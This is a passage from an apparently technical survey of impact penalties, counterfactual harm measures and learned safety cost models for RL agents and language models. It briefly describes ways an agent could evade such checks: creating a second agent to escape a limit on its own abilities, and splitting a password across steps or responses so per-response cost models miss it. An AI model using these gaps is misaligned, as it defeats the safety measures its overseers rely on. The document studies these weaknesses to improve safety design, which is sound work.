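All of these penalties are sums over steps, so the agent can learn from them with ordinary algorithms. The hard part is calculating each term. With the starting-state baseline, a term depends on the current state and a fixed starting state. With the stepwise baseline, if the environment is deterministic, it depends on the last state and action. Both are Markov costs for a designer who knows the environment's dynamics, as the first half of Theorem 3 implies. The inaction baseline also requires the state the environment would now be in if the agent had never acted. State augmentation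 can supply this by adding a simulated copy of that environment to the state.

Random events make the simulation harder. Suppose a visitor walking through the room knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. The agent shouldn't stop the visitor on those occasions, and it shouldn't break the vase itself on the others. The comparison must therefore use what the visitor would have done this time, not what visitors do on average. A simulator can replay the same random events without the agent, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

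The baseline also determines how often the agent is penalized for the same loss. Under the inaction baseline, the agent is penalized for a deleted file at every later step, while under the stepwise baseline it is penalized only once, as with the entry cost for an irreversible harm.

### Why a change in potential can cancel out

A simpler idea is to give every state a fixed number, its *potential* Φ, such as the number of files lost so far, and charge the agent for increases. If the charge at each step is the discounted change γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), where *s*′ is now the next state, it has no effect on the best policy in a run that never ends. Most of the terms cancel when the agent adds them up:

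$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term on the right shrinks to zero as *T* grows, leaving −Φ(*s*₀), which is the same for every policy. This kind of change to a reward is usually called *potential shaping*, and Skalse and Abate mention it as one of the changes that never affect how a reward ranks policies.

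With γ = 0.9, for example, deleting a file raises Φ from 0 to 1 and incurs a penalty of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. At every later step the penalty is 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. The discounted sum of these later penalties is −0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −0.9, which cancels the initial penalty.

In a run that stops after *T* steps, the term γᵀΦ(*s*_T) remains, so the penalty depends only on the final state. Naiff and Goel describe a 2022 method that works this way, with the distance from a baseline as the potential. It lets the agent make a temporary mess, which designers often want to allow. But in a long run, discounting shrinks the penalty for any damage left at the end to almost nothing, as it does with a late deletion.

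Counting only losses prevents later steps from cancelling a penalty. If the penalty is max(γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), 0), deleting the file adds 0.9, which is never subtracted later. When deleting the file earns a reward of 0.5, the agent deletes it under the first penalty and keeps it under the second. But repairs don't reduce the second penalty, so an agent that deletes a file and then restores it is penalized as much as one that leaves it deleted.

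*Learning the Arrow of Time* (Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) penalises increases in a potential learned by a neural network trained on an agent's random behaviour. The network learns to give higher numbers to states that tend to come later, so the potential rises at steps that random behaviour rarely reverses. (The penalty leaves γ out of the change in potential, but it also counts only increases.) In a small world with vases, the potential rose by about the same amount each time the agent broke one and stayed level while it walked around. Breaking a hundred vases therefore adds about a hundred times the penalty of breaking one, which isn't true of relative reachability when all states have equal weight.

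This method needs no baseline simulation, but it penalizes the agent for every increase in the potential, including those it didn't cause. When Rahaman and colleagues added a clock to the state, the potential rose as time passed. An agent with this penalty might also have a reason to take the sushi off the belt.

### Keeping future tasks possible

Side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place, and Krakovna and colleagues (2020) try to derive a penalty from this reason. The agent earns a bonus for how quickly it could complete a possible next task, averaged over many tasks. Each task is to reach some goal state, and being *n* steps away from it is worth γⁿ.

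By itself, this bonus leads to interference, because once a dish is eaten, no later task that involves it can be completed. The paper therefore adds an imaginary second agent, which starts from the inaction baseline and heads for the same goal. The agent gets the bonus only when both have arrived, so the bonus is γ to the power of the larger number of steps. If the agent is 5 steps away and the second agent is 3 steps away, the bonus is γ⁵. If the agent is only 2 steps away, the bonus is γ³, so the agent gains nothing from being closer to the goal than it would have been under the baseline.

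When nothing is random, this bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability with discounting. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in this case an agent with no other task can do no better than follow the baseline, so the bonus never rewards interference.

Researchers compared a future-tasks bonus with a bonus for keeping only the starting state reachable. In a puzzle with two coins and two boxes, coins disappear when the agent collects them, so it can't return to the starting state whatever it does with the boxes. The agent with the simpler bonus pushed both boxes into places it couldn't recover them from, as did an agent with no bonus. The future-tasks agent went around the boxes. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory, and a neural-network approximation averaged about one such side effect per run, compared with three for the agent with no bonus.

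### When the task itself is irreversible

A common objection to preserving the ability to return to the starting state is that some jobs require irreversible acts. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so a strict rule against losing the starting state would forbid omelettes, however much people wanted them.

Krakovna and colleagues reply that their measure is a penalty rather than a constraint. The reward for making an omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs, but the small gain from a shorter path doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase. The penalty also has to keep rising with further damage, so that after breaking the eggs, an agent still has a reason not to set the kitchen on fire. The box world and the coin puzzle support this reply on a small scale.

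But under any penalty, the agent will still accept the damage if the reward is large enough, so the reply depends on the weight β. In the 2018 experiments, the researchers chose β by checking a performance score that included the side effect. A designer who hasn't foreseen the side effect can't do that. In 2020 they used the largest weight at which the agent could still do its job, and finding that weight requires only the task reward. Naiff and Goel point out that lowering the weight until the agent becomes useful assumes that it becomes useful before it becomes harmful. Some harm may also appear too late for anyone to notice during tuning.

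A further problem is that reachability and attainable utility measure what the *agent* can do. A powerful agent might change the world drastically and still be able to achieve most goals. It could also get around a limit on its own abilities by creating a second agent whose abilities don't count. On a smaller scale, a file agent with an administrator's rights may be able to restore a document that the accountants can't, so the penalty for moving the document out of their reach would be small.

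### Tests in larger environments

Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, so a world with a billion states would need 10¹⁸ values. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a harder test for side effects, concluded that neither relative reachability nor attainable utility was ready for large, changing environments.

A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried attainable utility in SafeLife. The environment is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns rewards for creating or removing certain cells, and the side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without it. The penalty used a single auxiliary reward, which a neural network derived from random exploration.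 Compared with the same learning algorithm without a penalty, the results were:

| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green cells nearby | 28% | higher |
| Create cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | lower |
| Remove cells | about 75% | similar |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

An agent with a cruder penalty, for any difference from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than one with the attainable utility penalty in the second and third tasks, but it earned less reward. In the fourth, where the world changes by itself, it usually earned no reward. This fits the gridworld results, where the starting state was a poor baseline whenever something other than the agent was moving.

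The researchers tested the agents in the same environments they had trained in, so the results are weak evidence of how the agents would behave in unfamiliar ones. The agent's behavior was also sensitive to the penalty's weight. The standard weight was 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

POLAR, a 2026 method, searches for a way to undo an agent's next action before allowing it. This is close to unreachability with a stepwise baseline, since it checks whether the agent could get back to the state it would be in if it did nothing. POLAR blocks actions instead of penalizing them, so it doesn't need a penalty weight, but it may also block irreversible actions that the task requires, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

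## Harms defined by what would have happened otherwise

Judging whether an agent harmed someone often requires a baseline too. But sometimes a harm depends on context only because the state leaves out a fact, such as whether a colleague agreed to an edit, and recording that fact makes the cost Markov again.

In other cases, even a complete record is not enough to determine whether the agent did harm. Suppose the file agent runs a repair tool on a damaged document, and the document becomes unreadable. The agent destroyed the document if it would otherwise have stayed readable, but only failed to help if it would have become unreadable anyway. A log can record everything that happened on the server, but not what would have happened without the repair. This harm is *counterfactual*, meaning that it depends on an alternative that did not occur.

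### Two treatments with the same survival rate

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) illustrate the problem with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction.

In their model, patients vary in three independent traits. Half are robust, meaning they recover without treatment, 40 per cent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 per cent are allergic to treatment 2. Under treatment 1, a patient dies only if they are resistant and not robust, which has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Under treatment 2, a patient dies only if they are allergic, which also has probability 0.2. Under either treatment, 80 per cent of patients survive.

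The harm is the share of patients who die but would have lived without treatment. Nobody who dies under treatment 1 is robust, so all of them would have died anyway and the harm is 0. Under treatment 2, half of the allergic patients are robust, so the harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. For 100 patients:

| | Lives either way | Dies, would have lived untreated | Lives, would have died untreated | Dies either way |
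|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 50 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Treatment 2 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 |

A cost of 1 per death gives both treatments an expected cost of 0.2. Hospital records show who received which treatment and who died, but not which column a death belongs in.

A larger trial wouldn't help. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive the tightest limits that survival rates can place on such a quantity. Write *Y*₀ for a patient's outcome without treatment and *Y*ₐ for the outcome with treatment *a*, where 1 means survival. Then

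$$\max\{0,\,P(Y_0=1)-P(Y_a=1)\} \;\le\; P(Y_0=1,\,Y_a=0) \;\le\; \min\{P(Y_0=1),\,P(Y_a=0)\}.$$

For both treatments, the harm lies between max(0, 0.5 − 0.8) = 0 and min(0.5, 0.2) = 0.2. The harm from Treatment 2 would be 0 if only patients who were going to die had the allergy, and 0.2 if only robust patients had it. The survival rates would be the same in both cases.

A test for robustness would settle the question. Robust patients would all survive under treatment 1, but only 80 per cent would under treatment 2. Since they all survive untreated, every death among them is a harm, and the trial would give harm rates of exactly 0 and 0.1. The designer could then add the test result to the state and assign a Markov cost of 1 whenever a robust patient dies. So a counterfactual harm can become an ordinary one if someone can measure the traits that determine both outcomes, but for most decisions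 nobody can.

### Measuring harm against a default action

Richens and colleagues start from a view in philosophy called the *counterfactual comparative account*, on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. They compare the action *a* with a chosen default action *ā*, which may be doing nothing, giving a placebo or following a clinical guideline. Let *U*(*a*, *y*) be how good outcome *y* is for the person after action *a*. Leaving out background information about the case, the *counterfactual harm* is

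$$h(a,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,y^*)-U(a,y)\}.$$

The sum runs over the outcomes *y*\* that the default might have produced, given what did happen. Half of the patients who die under treatment 2 would have lived untreated, so each death under treatment 2 has a harm of 0.5. Averaging over all patients gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, as before.

The benefit *b* is the same expression with the two utilities swapped. In each case the gain from *a* is its benefit minus its harm, because at most one of them is above zero. Taking averages gives the harm–benefit identity:

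$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid a]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid\bar a]=\mathbb{E}[b\mid a]-\mathbb{E}[h\mid a].$$

For treatment 1 the right side is 0.3 − 0, and for treatment 2 it is 0.4 − 0.1. Both equal the rise in survival from 0.5 to 0.8. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept causing one more death in exchange for saving one more life.

To change this, Richens and colleagues subtract the harm a second time, with a weight λ. The *harm-penalised utility* is

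$$V(a,y)=U(a,y)-\lambda\,h(a,y).$$

Treatment 1 now scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so treatment 1 scores higher for any positive λ. With λ = 2, the agent accepts an extra unit of harm only if it brings at least three extra units of benefit.

Penalising counterfactual harm differs from disliking risk. In another of their examples, Alice has an investment with an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. An AI assistant can multiply the stake by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return $80. Suppose the assistant maximises the average return minus 0.005 times the variance. It cancels, because cancelling scores 80 and the clever trade scores only 110 − 50 = 60. No weight on the variance would make it choose the clever trade, even though that trade leaves Alice better off whatever the market does. An assistant that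 penalises counterfactual harm chooses the trade only if λ is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies the stake by 20.

### Objectives that use only observed outcomes

Richens and colleagues prove that no reward can replace counterfactuals everywhere, even one that penalises deaths after treatment 2 more heavily. Their theorem covers every *factual* objective, meaning the average of some score that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the actual outcome. This includes an ordinary reward and a reward minus a weighted cost.

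An action is *strictly harmful* if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. The theorem applies to a single decision with a default and at least two other actions, in which no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome. The person must also care enough about outcomes that the best result of each of these actions is better than the worst result of any other. Under these conditions, for every factual objective, the link between actions and outcomes can change so that some policy with the highest score on that objective is strictly harmful.

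Two hospitals can have the same survival rates for each treatment but different harms. In the first, treatments 1 and 2 have harms of 0 and 0.1, as above. In the second, the patients who die under treatment 1 would all have recovered untreated, so its harm is 0.2, while treatment 2 still has a harm of 0.1. A factual objective gives each treatment the same score in both hospitals, so favouring treatment 1 causes needless harm in the second, and favouring treatment 2 causes it in the first. Retraining on new data doesn't help, because the two hospitals produce the same data.

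The proof restricts which actions the agent can choose from. This matters because an objective that always rewards the default action is factual but never strictly harmful, since the default has zero harm compared with itself. Such an objective would not help a doctor who has a better treatment than the default. The theorem shows that a damaging change exists, but not that one is likely.

Maximising the harm-penalised utility is never strictly harmful for any λ above zero, because an action with at least as much utility and less harm would have scored higher. But this guarantee assumes that the agent knows the causal model of the hospital it is in. An agent that knows only survival rates can't tell the two hospitals apart, whatever its objective. The theorem is therefore a strong argument that designers need causal knowledge.

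### Choosing a drug dose

Richens and colleagues tested the idea on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, using a published model that combines several randomised trials. The model predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose, and the default is no drug. The best dose is 19.3 mg a day without a harm penalty and 17.3 mg with λ = 100. A somewhat lower dose reduces the harm by 90 per cent and the average improvement by only 2 per cent. A smaller reduction in dose halves the harm and reduces the average improvement by 0.2 per cent.

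These percentages look impressive partly because the harm is so small. With the model's published parameters, the average improvement at 19.3 mg is about 10.4 points on the symptom scale, and the expected harm is about 0.005 points. Only about 4 patients in 1,000 do worse than they would have without the drug. This is why λ has to be so large to change the dose. The calculation also assumes that the rest of a patient's luck would have been the same at any dose, which no trial can check because a patient can't be observed on two doses at the same time.

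### Charging counterfactual harm at each step

None of this prevents the harm from being additive. For an agent that makes a series of decisions, such as treating depression over several months, Richens and colleagues calculate the harm of each step from the current state *s*, the action *a* and the next state *s*′:

$$h(s,a,s')=\sum_{s^*}P(s^*\mid s,a,s')\,\max\{0,\;R(s,\bar a(s),s^*)-R(s,a,s')\}.$$

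Here *R* is the reward for one step, *ā*(*s*) is the default action in state *s*, and *s*\* is the state that action would have led to. The agent subtracts λ times this harm from its reward at each step and adds up the results. The harm is therefore additive, but computing it requires the causal model. A designer who has that model can treat the harm as an ordinary Markov cost, and a CMDP could limit its expected total.

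If a hidden trait such as an allergy persists across steps, earlier reactions are also evidence of what would have happened, so the state has to include them.

A designer without the full model can set the penalty to the upper bound from Tian and Pearl's inequality. Richens and colleagues point out that this keeps the agent at least as averse to harm as intended. But it can also remove the distinction the designer wanted between the two treatments, since both then receive a penalty of 0.2. More causal knowledge narrows the range, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops tighter bounds for partly known causal structures.

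### A fresh default or a default policy

The formula above chooses a new default in whatever state the agent has reached, and compares rewards for one step only. A designer could instead ask how much better the whole episode would have gone under a default policy from the start. The two methods can disagree in either direction. In these two-night examples, each pair of numbers gives the reward on the first night and the second:

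| What the agent does | Actual rewards | Default policy from the start | Fresh default each night | Harm over the episode | Sum of one-step harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a file that someone needs tomorrow | 1, 0 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Slows the server tonight to make it faster tomorrow | −2, 5 | 0, 0 | 0, 5 | 0 | 2 |

When the agent deletes the file, it frees some space, so the first night looks better than it would under the default action. On the second night, the file is already gone and the default action can't restore it, so the agent looks no worse than the default. The one-step method therefore misses the entire loss. It makes the opposite mistake with the server, where it penalizes a brief slowdown even though the later benefits outweigh it.

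The designer can correct both by looking further ahead. At each step, this means comparing what happens if the default policy runs from now on with what happens if the agent acts first and the default policy runs afterward. Deleting the file then has a harm of 10 − 1 = 9 on the first night, and slowing the server has none.

Measuring harm step by step can still give a different answer from measuring it over the whole episode. Suppose the agent recovers a lost file worth 5 on the first night and makes an error that loses 3 on the second, while the default policy would have earned nothing on either. Over the whole episode, people are better off by 2, so the harm is zero. Measured step by step, the second night has a harm of 3, even when each step's later effects are counted. If both events affect the same person, either answer is defensible. If the error hurts somebody else, the step-by-step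 answer is better, because helping one person doesn't compensate another.

The episode-wide comparison is also harder to calculate as the agent acts. The state must include a simulated copy of the world, as it does for the inaction baseline for side effects, plus the running difference between the two totals.

### Who chooses the default?

The *omission problem* is the objection that the comparative account counts every failure to help someone as a harm. Alice could have given Bob a set of golf clubs, and Bob would have been better off, but most people wouldn't say that she harmed him by keeping them. Richens and colleagues answer that the default here is not to give the clubs, so keeping them does no harm. If Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand them over, and keeping them does harm him. An agent can use a record of the payment, like a record of consent,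 to determine which default applies, but it still needs a causal model to work out what would have happened under that default.

Richens and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the default. They regard this as a strength, since a doctor and a passer-by may both leave a patient untreated, but only the doctor fails in a duty by doing so. The designer of a cost function therefore has the extra work of choosing a default, and the measured harm can depend heavily on that choice. For example, if the default is the agent's own usual behaviour, its harm is zero whenever it behaves as usual.

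*Pre-emption* is a harder problem. Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so on a simple comparison Alice did no harm. The same could happen with two file agents if the first deletes a document at noon that the second would have deleted at one o'clock. The first agent's harm is zero because the document would have been deleted anyway, and the second's is zero because it did nothing, so neither incurs a cost even though the document is gone.

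Richens and colleagues deal with this by measuring harm along chosen causal paths. They hold Eve's behaviour fixed at what she actually did, which was nothing, and find that Bob would have kept his clubs if Alice had left them alone. But excluding the path through another person's behaviour isn't always right. In another example, Alice shoots a captive to spare him a worse death by torture. The causal structure is the same as when a thief steals $1 and so prevents a second thief from stealing $2, yet many people would say that the thief did harm and the shooter, overall, did not. Richens and colleagues therefore use the path-specific measure for the theft and the total effect for the shooting, but an agent could not work out which to use from the causal model alone.

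### Harm as causing a bad outcome

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default *utility*, the level of well-being that a person can reasonably expect. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The outcome is worse for them than the default utility.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

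The second condition uses a formal definition of *actual causation*, which lets the analyst hold some facts at their actual values while changing the action. This handles pre-emption without a separate choice of paths. With Eve's inaction held fixed, Bob would have kept his clubs if Alice hadn't stolen them, so her theft caused the loss. The definition also handles the case of the doctor who follows the guideline and prescribes a drug that triggers a rare, severe reaction. Beckers and colleagues object that if the guideline is the default action, Richens and colleagues' measure gives a harm of zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the guideline doesn't have to be the default, and that comparing the drug with no treatment shows the harm.

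Beckers and colleagues apply their definition to a self-driving car that will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds. The manufacturer assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures the driver, Bob. The outcome has a utility of 1 if Bob is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the vehicle. With a default utility of 1, the car harmed Bob, because he would have been unhurt without the swerve if we hold fixed that he didn't hit the vehicle. But it didn't *strictly* harm him, because strict harm also requires that the alternative would really have turned out at least as well. If the car could have alerted Bob instead, and he could have steered around the vehicle, the car did strictly harm him. The manufacturer and Bob can agree on the definition and still disagree about which options the car had.

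Richens and colleagues argue that this account finds harm too easily. In their counterexample, a soldier is drowning while two enemy snipers watch. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier is shot. If we hold fixed that the first sniper didn't shoot, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier, even though the soldier was certain to die either way.

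They also object to a quantitative version of the account, which compares each outcome with the best that any available action would have produced. In the medical example, 20 per cent of patients die under treatment 1, and 80 per cent of those would have lived under treatment 2, which gives a harm of 0.16. Treatment 2 also has a harm of 0.16, since 80 per cent of the patients it kills would have lived under treatment 1. This version can't distinguish the two treatments, although it may suit a doctor who could have tested each patient first.

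The measure with a default action is the more practical of the two as a per-step cost because it is an average that software can calculate or bound, whereas deciding actual causation is computationally intractable in general. Beckers and colleagues expect the models that matter in practice to be small enough to check by hand or by listing every possibility, which seems more plausible for a court case than for training an agent.

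### Inferring an agent's view of its own harm

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much an observer who sees an agent's actions and their outcomes can infer about whether the agent believes those actions do harm. They assume that the agent acts on an internal causal model that correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the agent trained. The agent's perceived harm is then the expected counterfactual harm according to that model.

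The paper concludes that behaviour limits the perceived harm to a range but doesn't determine it. For treatment 2, Tian and Pearl's inequality puts the share of patients harmed between 0 and 0.2. (The formula printed in the paper gives 0.3 to 0.5, but that is the range for the share of patients who survive either way.) Two medical agents could prescribe the same drugs to the same patients with the same results, while one models treatment 2 as harming nobody and the other models it as killing 20% of all patients, each of whom would otherwise have lived.

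Perceived fairness is even harder to infer. Bellot and colleagues define it as whether, in the agent's model, a person would have fared equally well had they belonged to a different group. If utility runs from 0 to 1, the possible values of the difference in utility between the two cases always span a full unit, however much of the agent's behaviour the observer has seen.

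## What cost and reward models learned from human judgements assume

Designers who learn a cost from people's comparisons still choose its form. That form limits which harms the cost can represent, however many comparisons people make.

### Fitting a score to comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set the pattern for agents that act step by step. They showed people pairs of clips of simulated robots and Atari games, each one to two seconds long, and a neural network learned a reward $\hat r$ for every step. The probability that a person prefers clip σ¹ to clip σ² is

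$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{R(\sigma^1)}+e^{R(\sigma^2)}}, \qquad R(\sigma)=\sum_t \hat r(o_t,a_t),$$

where *o*ₜ is what the agent observes at step *t* and *a*ₜ is its action. The fraction is the *Bradley–Terry model*, a 1952 formula for ranking things from paired comparisons. It says nothing about steps. The sum on the right is a separate assumption, and it is the one that matters for additive harms.

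Suppose the file agent in one clip tidies a folder and then sends out the two halves of a password in separate steps. The network currently gives these three steps rewards of 2, 0.5 and 0.5, for a total of 3. In the other clip, the agent tidies a smaller folder, answers a request and waits, for a total of 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The network predicts that a person will prefer the clip with the leak with probability *e*³/(*e*³ + *e*²), or about 73 per cent.

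The person picks the other clip. Training then lowers the rating of every step in the losing clip and raises the rating of every step in the winning clip, all by the same amount. If the network stored each rating separately and had a learning rate of 0.1, each rating would move by 0.073 and the prediction would fall to 64 per cent. The rating for tidying the folder falls as much as the rating for leaking either half of the password. Later clips in which the agent tidies the same folder without leaking anything can restore the rating for tidying, but more data can't fix the ratings of the two halves.

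To see why, suppose annotators compare four clips equally often: the agent sends nothing, half A, half B or both. They don't mind one half alone, and they prefer anything to the full leak 99 times in 100. If the network sees only the current action, the best additive fit gives each half a cost of about 1.25:

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first | Prediction of the best additive model |
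|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or one half | 50% | 78% |
| One half, or both halves | 99% | 78% |
| Nothing, or both halves | 99% | 92% |

The model overestimates the harm of one half and underestimates the harm of completing the pair. A model that scored each clip as a whole could match every row by assigning a cost of 0 to each of the first three clips and 4.6 to the full leak.

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still adds up predicted rewards over a clip, and notes that comparisons between clips don't determine the per-step rewards uniquely. Its annotators also record why they preferred a clip, and the model learns to predict those reasons. This may help the model identify which step led to the preference, but it doesn't change the assumption that rewards add up.

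### Whether people judge by adding

There is reason to doubt that people judge an experience by adding up its steps. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) point to known biases such as the peak–end rule, under which people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. An annotator who judges this way would rate ten slow nights about as badly as one.

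Early and colleagues also mention previous work on annotators who give more weight to what they saw recently. Such weights alone don't break additivity if the state includes the position in the clip.

Their own method still adds up step rewards, but each reward can depend on a learned memory as well as on the current state and action. This memory is the hidden state *h* of a recurrent neural network, which updates *h* as it processes the trajectory in order. It serves the same purpose as an automaton's memory, but nobody has to specify it. The network is trained on one overall score per trajectory instead of comparisons, and it learns step rewards that add up to that score.

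Early and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks. In one, a treasure zone gives a reward only if the agent has already collected a key from a second zone, but the state records only the agent's position. In another, the reward grows with the time the agent has spent in a charging zone. The researchers then gave agents the learned hidden state along with the learned reward. These agents matched, and sometimes beat, agents that could see the true hidden state and reward.

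A program generated the scores rather than people, so the experiment shows that a network can recover a hidden memory when the judgements depend on one, but not how often human judgements do. Christiano and colleagues had already suggested using a recurrent network for environments that the agent can't fully observe. In their Atari experiments, the reward depended on only the last four observations.

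People might also judge a clip by its *regret*, meaning how far it falls short of the best the agent could have done from the same starting point, counting the rewards expected after the clip ends. Suppose deleting a file frees space worth 1 today, but somebody will need the file tomorrow and lose 10 without it. If two clips both end today, the one where the agent deletes the file earns 1 and the one where it leaves the file alone earns 0, so an annotator who adds up rewards prefers the deletion. An annotator who judges by regret prefers the other clip, because deleting the file has a regret of 9 and leaving it alone has a regret of 0.

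Over a complete run from a fixed start, without randomness or discounting, regret is a constant minus the total reward, so both annotators would rank runs in the same order. They disagree only about clips that end before the consequences arrive. Designers therefore need to know what their annotators imagine happening after a clip ends, especially for irreversible harms. *SP3O* (2026) observes that learning from short segments is common but has no theoretical justification over learning from full trajectories.

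### One score for a whole response

Reward models for language models usually avoid the problem within a response. An annotator compares two complete answers to the same prompt, and the model gives each answer a single score. The score need not be a sum over words or sentences, so it can be high for an answer that contains both halves of a password and zero for an answer that contains only one.

Reinforcement learning still needs a reward or cost at each step. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement. Each step adds one token (a word or part of a word), the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the whole score arrives with the last token. A language model can handle a state that contains the entire history because it already takes the whole text as input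 and can apply what it learns from one text to similar ones.

This arrangement covers only a single response. If the model gives half A in one answer and half B in the next, each answer may have a cost of zero, in which case their sum is also zero. The same applies if the model gives the halves in two separate conversations, or to two users who later combine their answers. Across responses, training again averages the costs.

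### How safe answers offset a harmful one

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied constrained reinforcement learning to language models. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Their annotators ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked each answer as safe or unsafe under 14 categories of harm. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels.

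The labels are necessary because comparisons alone leave the zero point open. If every answer's cost rose by 5, every comparison would come out the same, but a limit on the average cost would mean something different. Dai and colleagues therefore imagine an answer exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, and give it a cost of 0. The cost model then treats a safety label as a comparison with this borderline answer, so that

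$$P(\text{answer } y \text{ is unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-C(y)}}.$$

Under this formula, a cost of 5 corresponds to a 99.3 per cent probability that the answer is unsafe, and a cost of −10 to a probability of about 0.005 per cent. The cost therefore reflects the model's estimate of how likely an answer is to be unsafe, not how much damage the answer would do.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most 0. This is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost over prompts and answers instead. Peng and colleagues call the result "safety compensation". In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though the second answer is unsafe.

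A CMDP with a limit of zero forbids every violation only if costs can't be negative, and here they can. An obviously safe answer about pasta gets a negative cost, which can offset the positive cost of an answer about explosives, even though the extra certainty that the pasta answer is safe doesn't benefit the person who asked for it.

To remove the credit, Peng and colleagues replace the cost *C* in the penalty with max(*C*, 0). Safe answers then count as zero, and the average can reach zero only if essentially every answer is safe. They compared this with Safe RLHF on two small models, Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B:

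| Model and training | Average cost | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before safety training | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama, no credit for safe answers | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |
| Alpaca, before safety training | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca, no credit for safe answers | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |

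The second row shows the compensation clearly, since the average is well below the limit while nearly a quarter of the answers are unsafe. It is less clear how much of the later improvement comes from removing the credit. The new method also lowered the average cost, and for Llama it ended with almost the same average and the same share of safe answers as Safe RLHF did for Alpaca. A stricter limit on the average might have achieved some of the gain. (GPT-4 judged a partly different set of prompts, so the last two columns aren't directly comparable.)

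Safe RLHF can still greatly reduce harm. In Dai and colleagues' own evaluation, three rounds of training, with new attacks on the model before the second and third, cut the share of harmful answers from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. This 2023 result is for a small model and covers only single questions and answers. They leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

Later research has looked for stronger limits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee how likely a trained model is to meet even the limit on average cost. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026), Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues consider the whole distribution of costs. They sort the new model's answers and the original model's answers from lowest to highest cost, then compare the two lists rank by rank. Ideally, the new model's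 cost is no higher at any rank, a condition called *first-order stochastic dominance*.

Their algorithm enforces a weaker condition. It averages the improvements over all ranks, counting any deterioration as zero, and requires this average to reach a set amount. If the original model has two answers with a cost of 0 and the new one has answers at −10 and 5, the average improvement is (10 + 0)/2 = 5. That meets a requirement of 5, although the new model has gained an unsafe answer. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on such deteriorations disappearing, and say this typically happens by the end of training.

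The version that counted only the most harmful answers produced 97 per cent safe answers, compared with 93 per cent for Safe RLHF and 92 per cent for the version with equal weights. These figures come from the same cost model that guided the training. Its advantage over Safe RLHF was much smaller on a separate set of harmful prompts judged by GPT-4o-mini, where it won on 29 per cent of prompts, tied on 47 per cent and lost on 25 per cent.

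### Right order, wrong average

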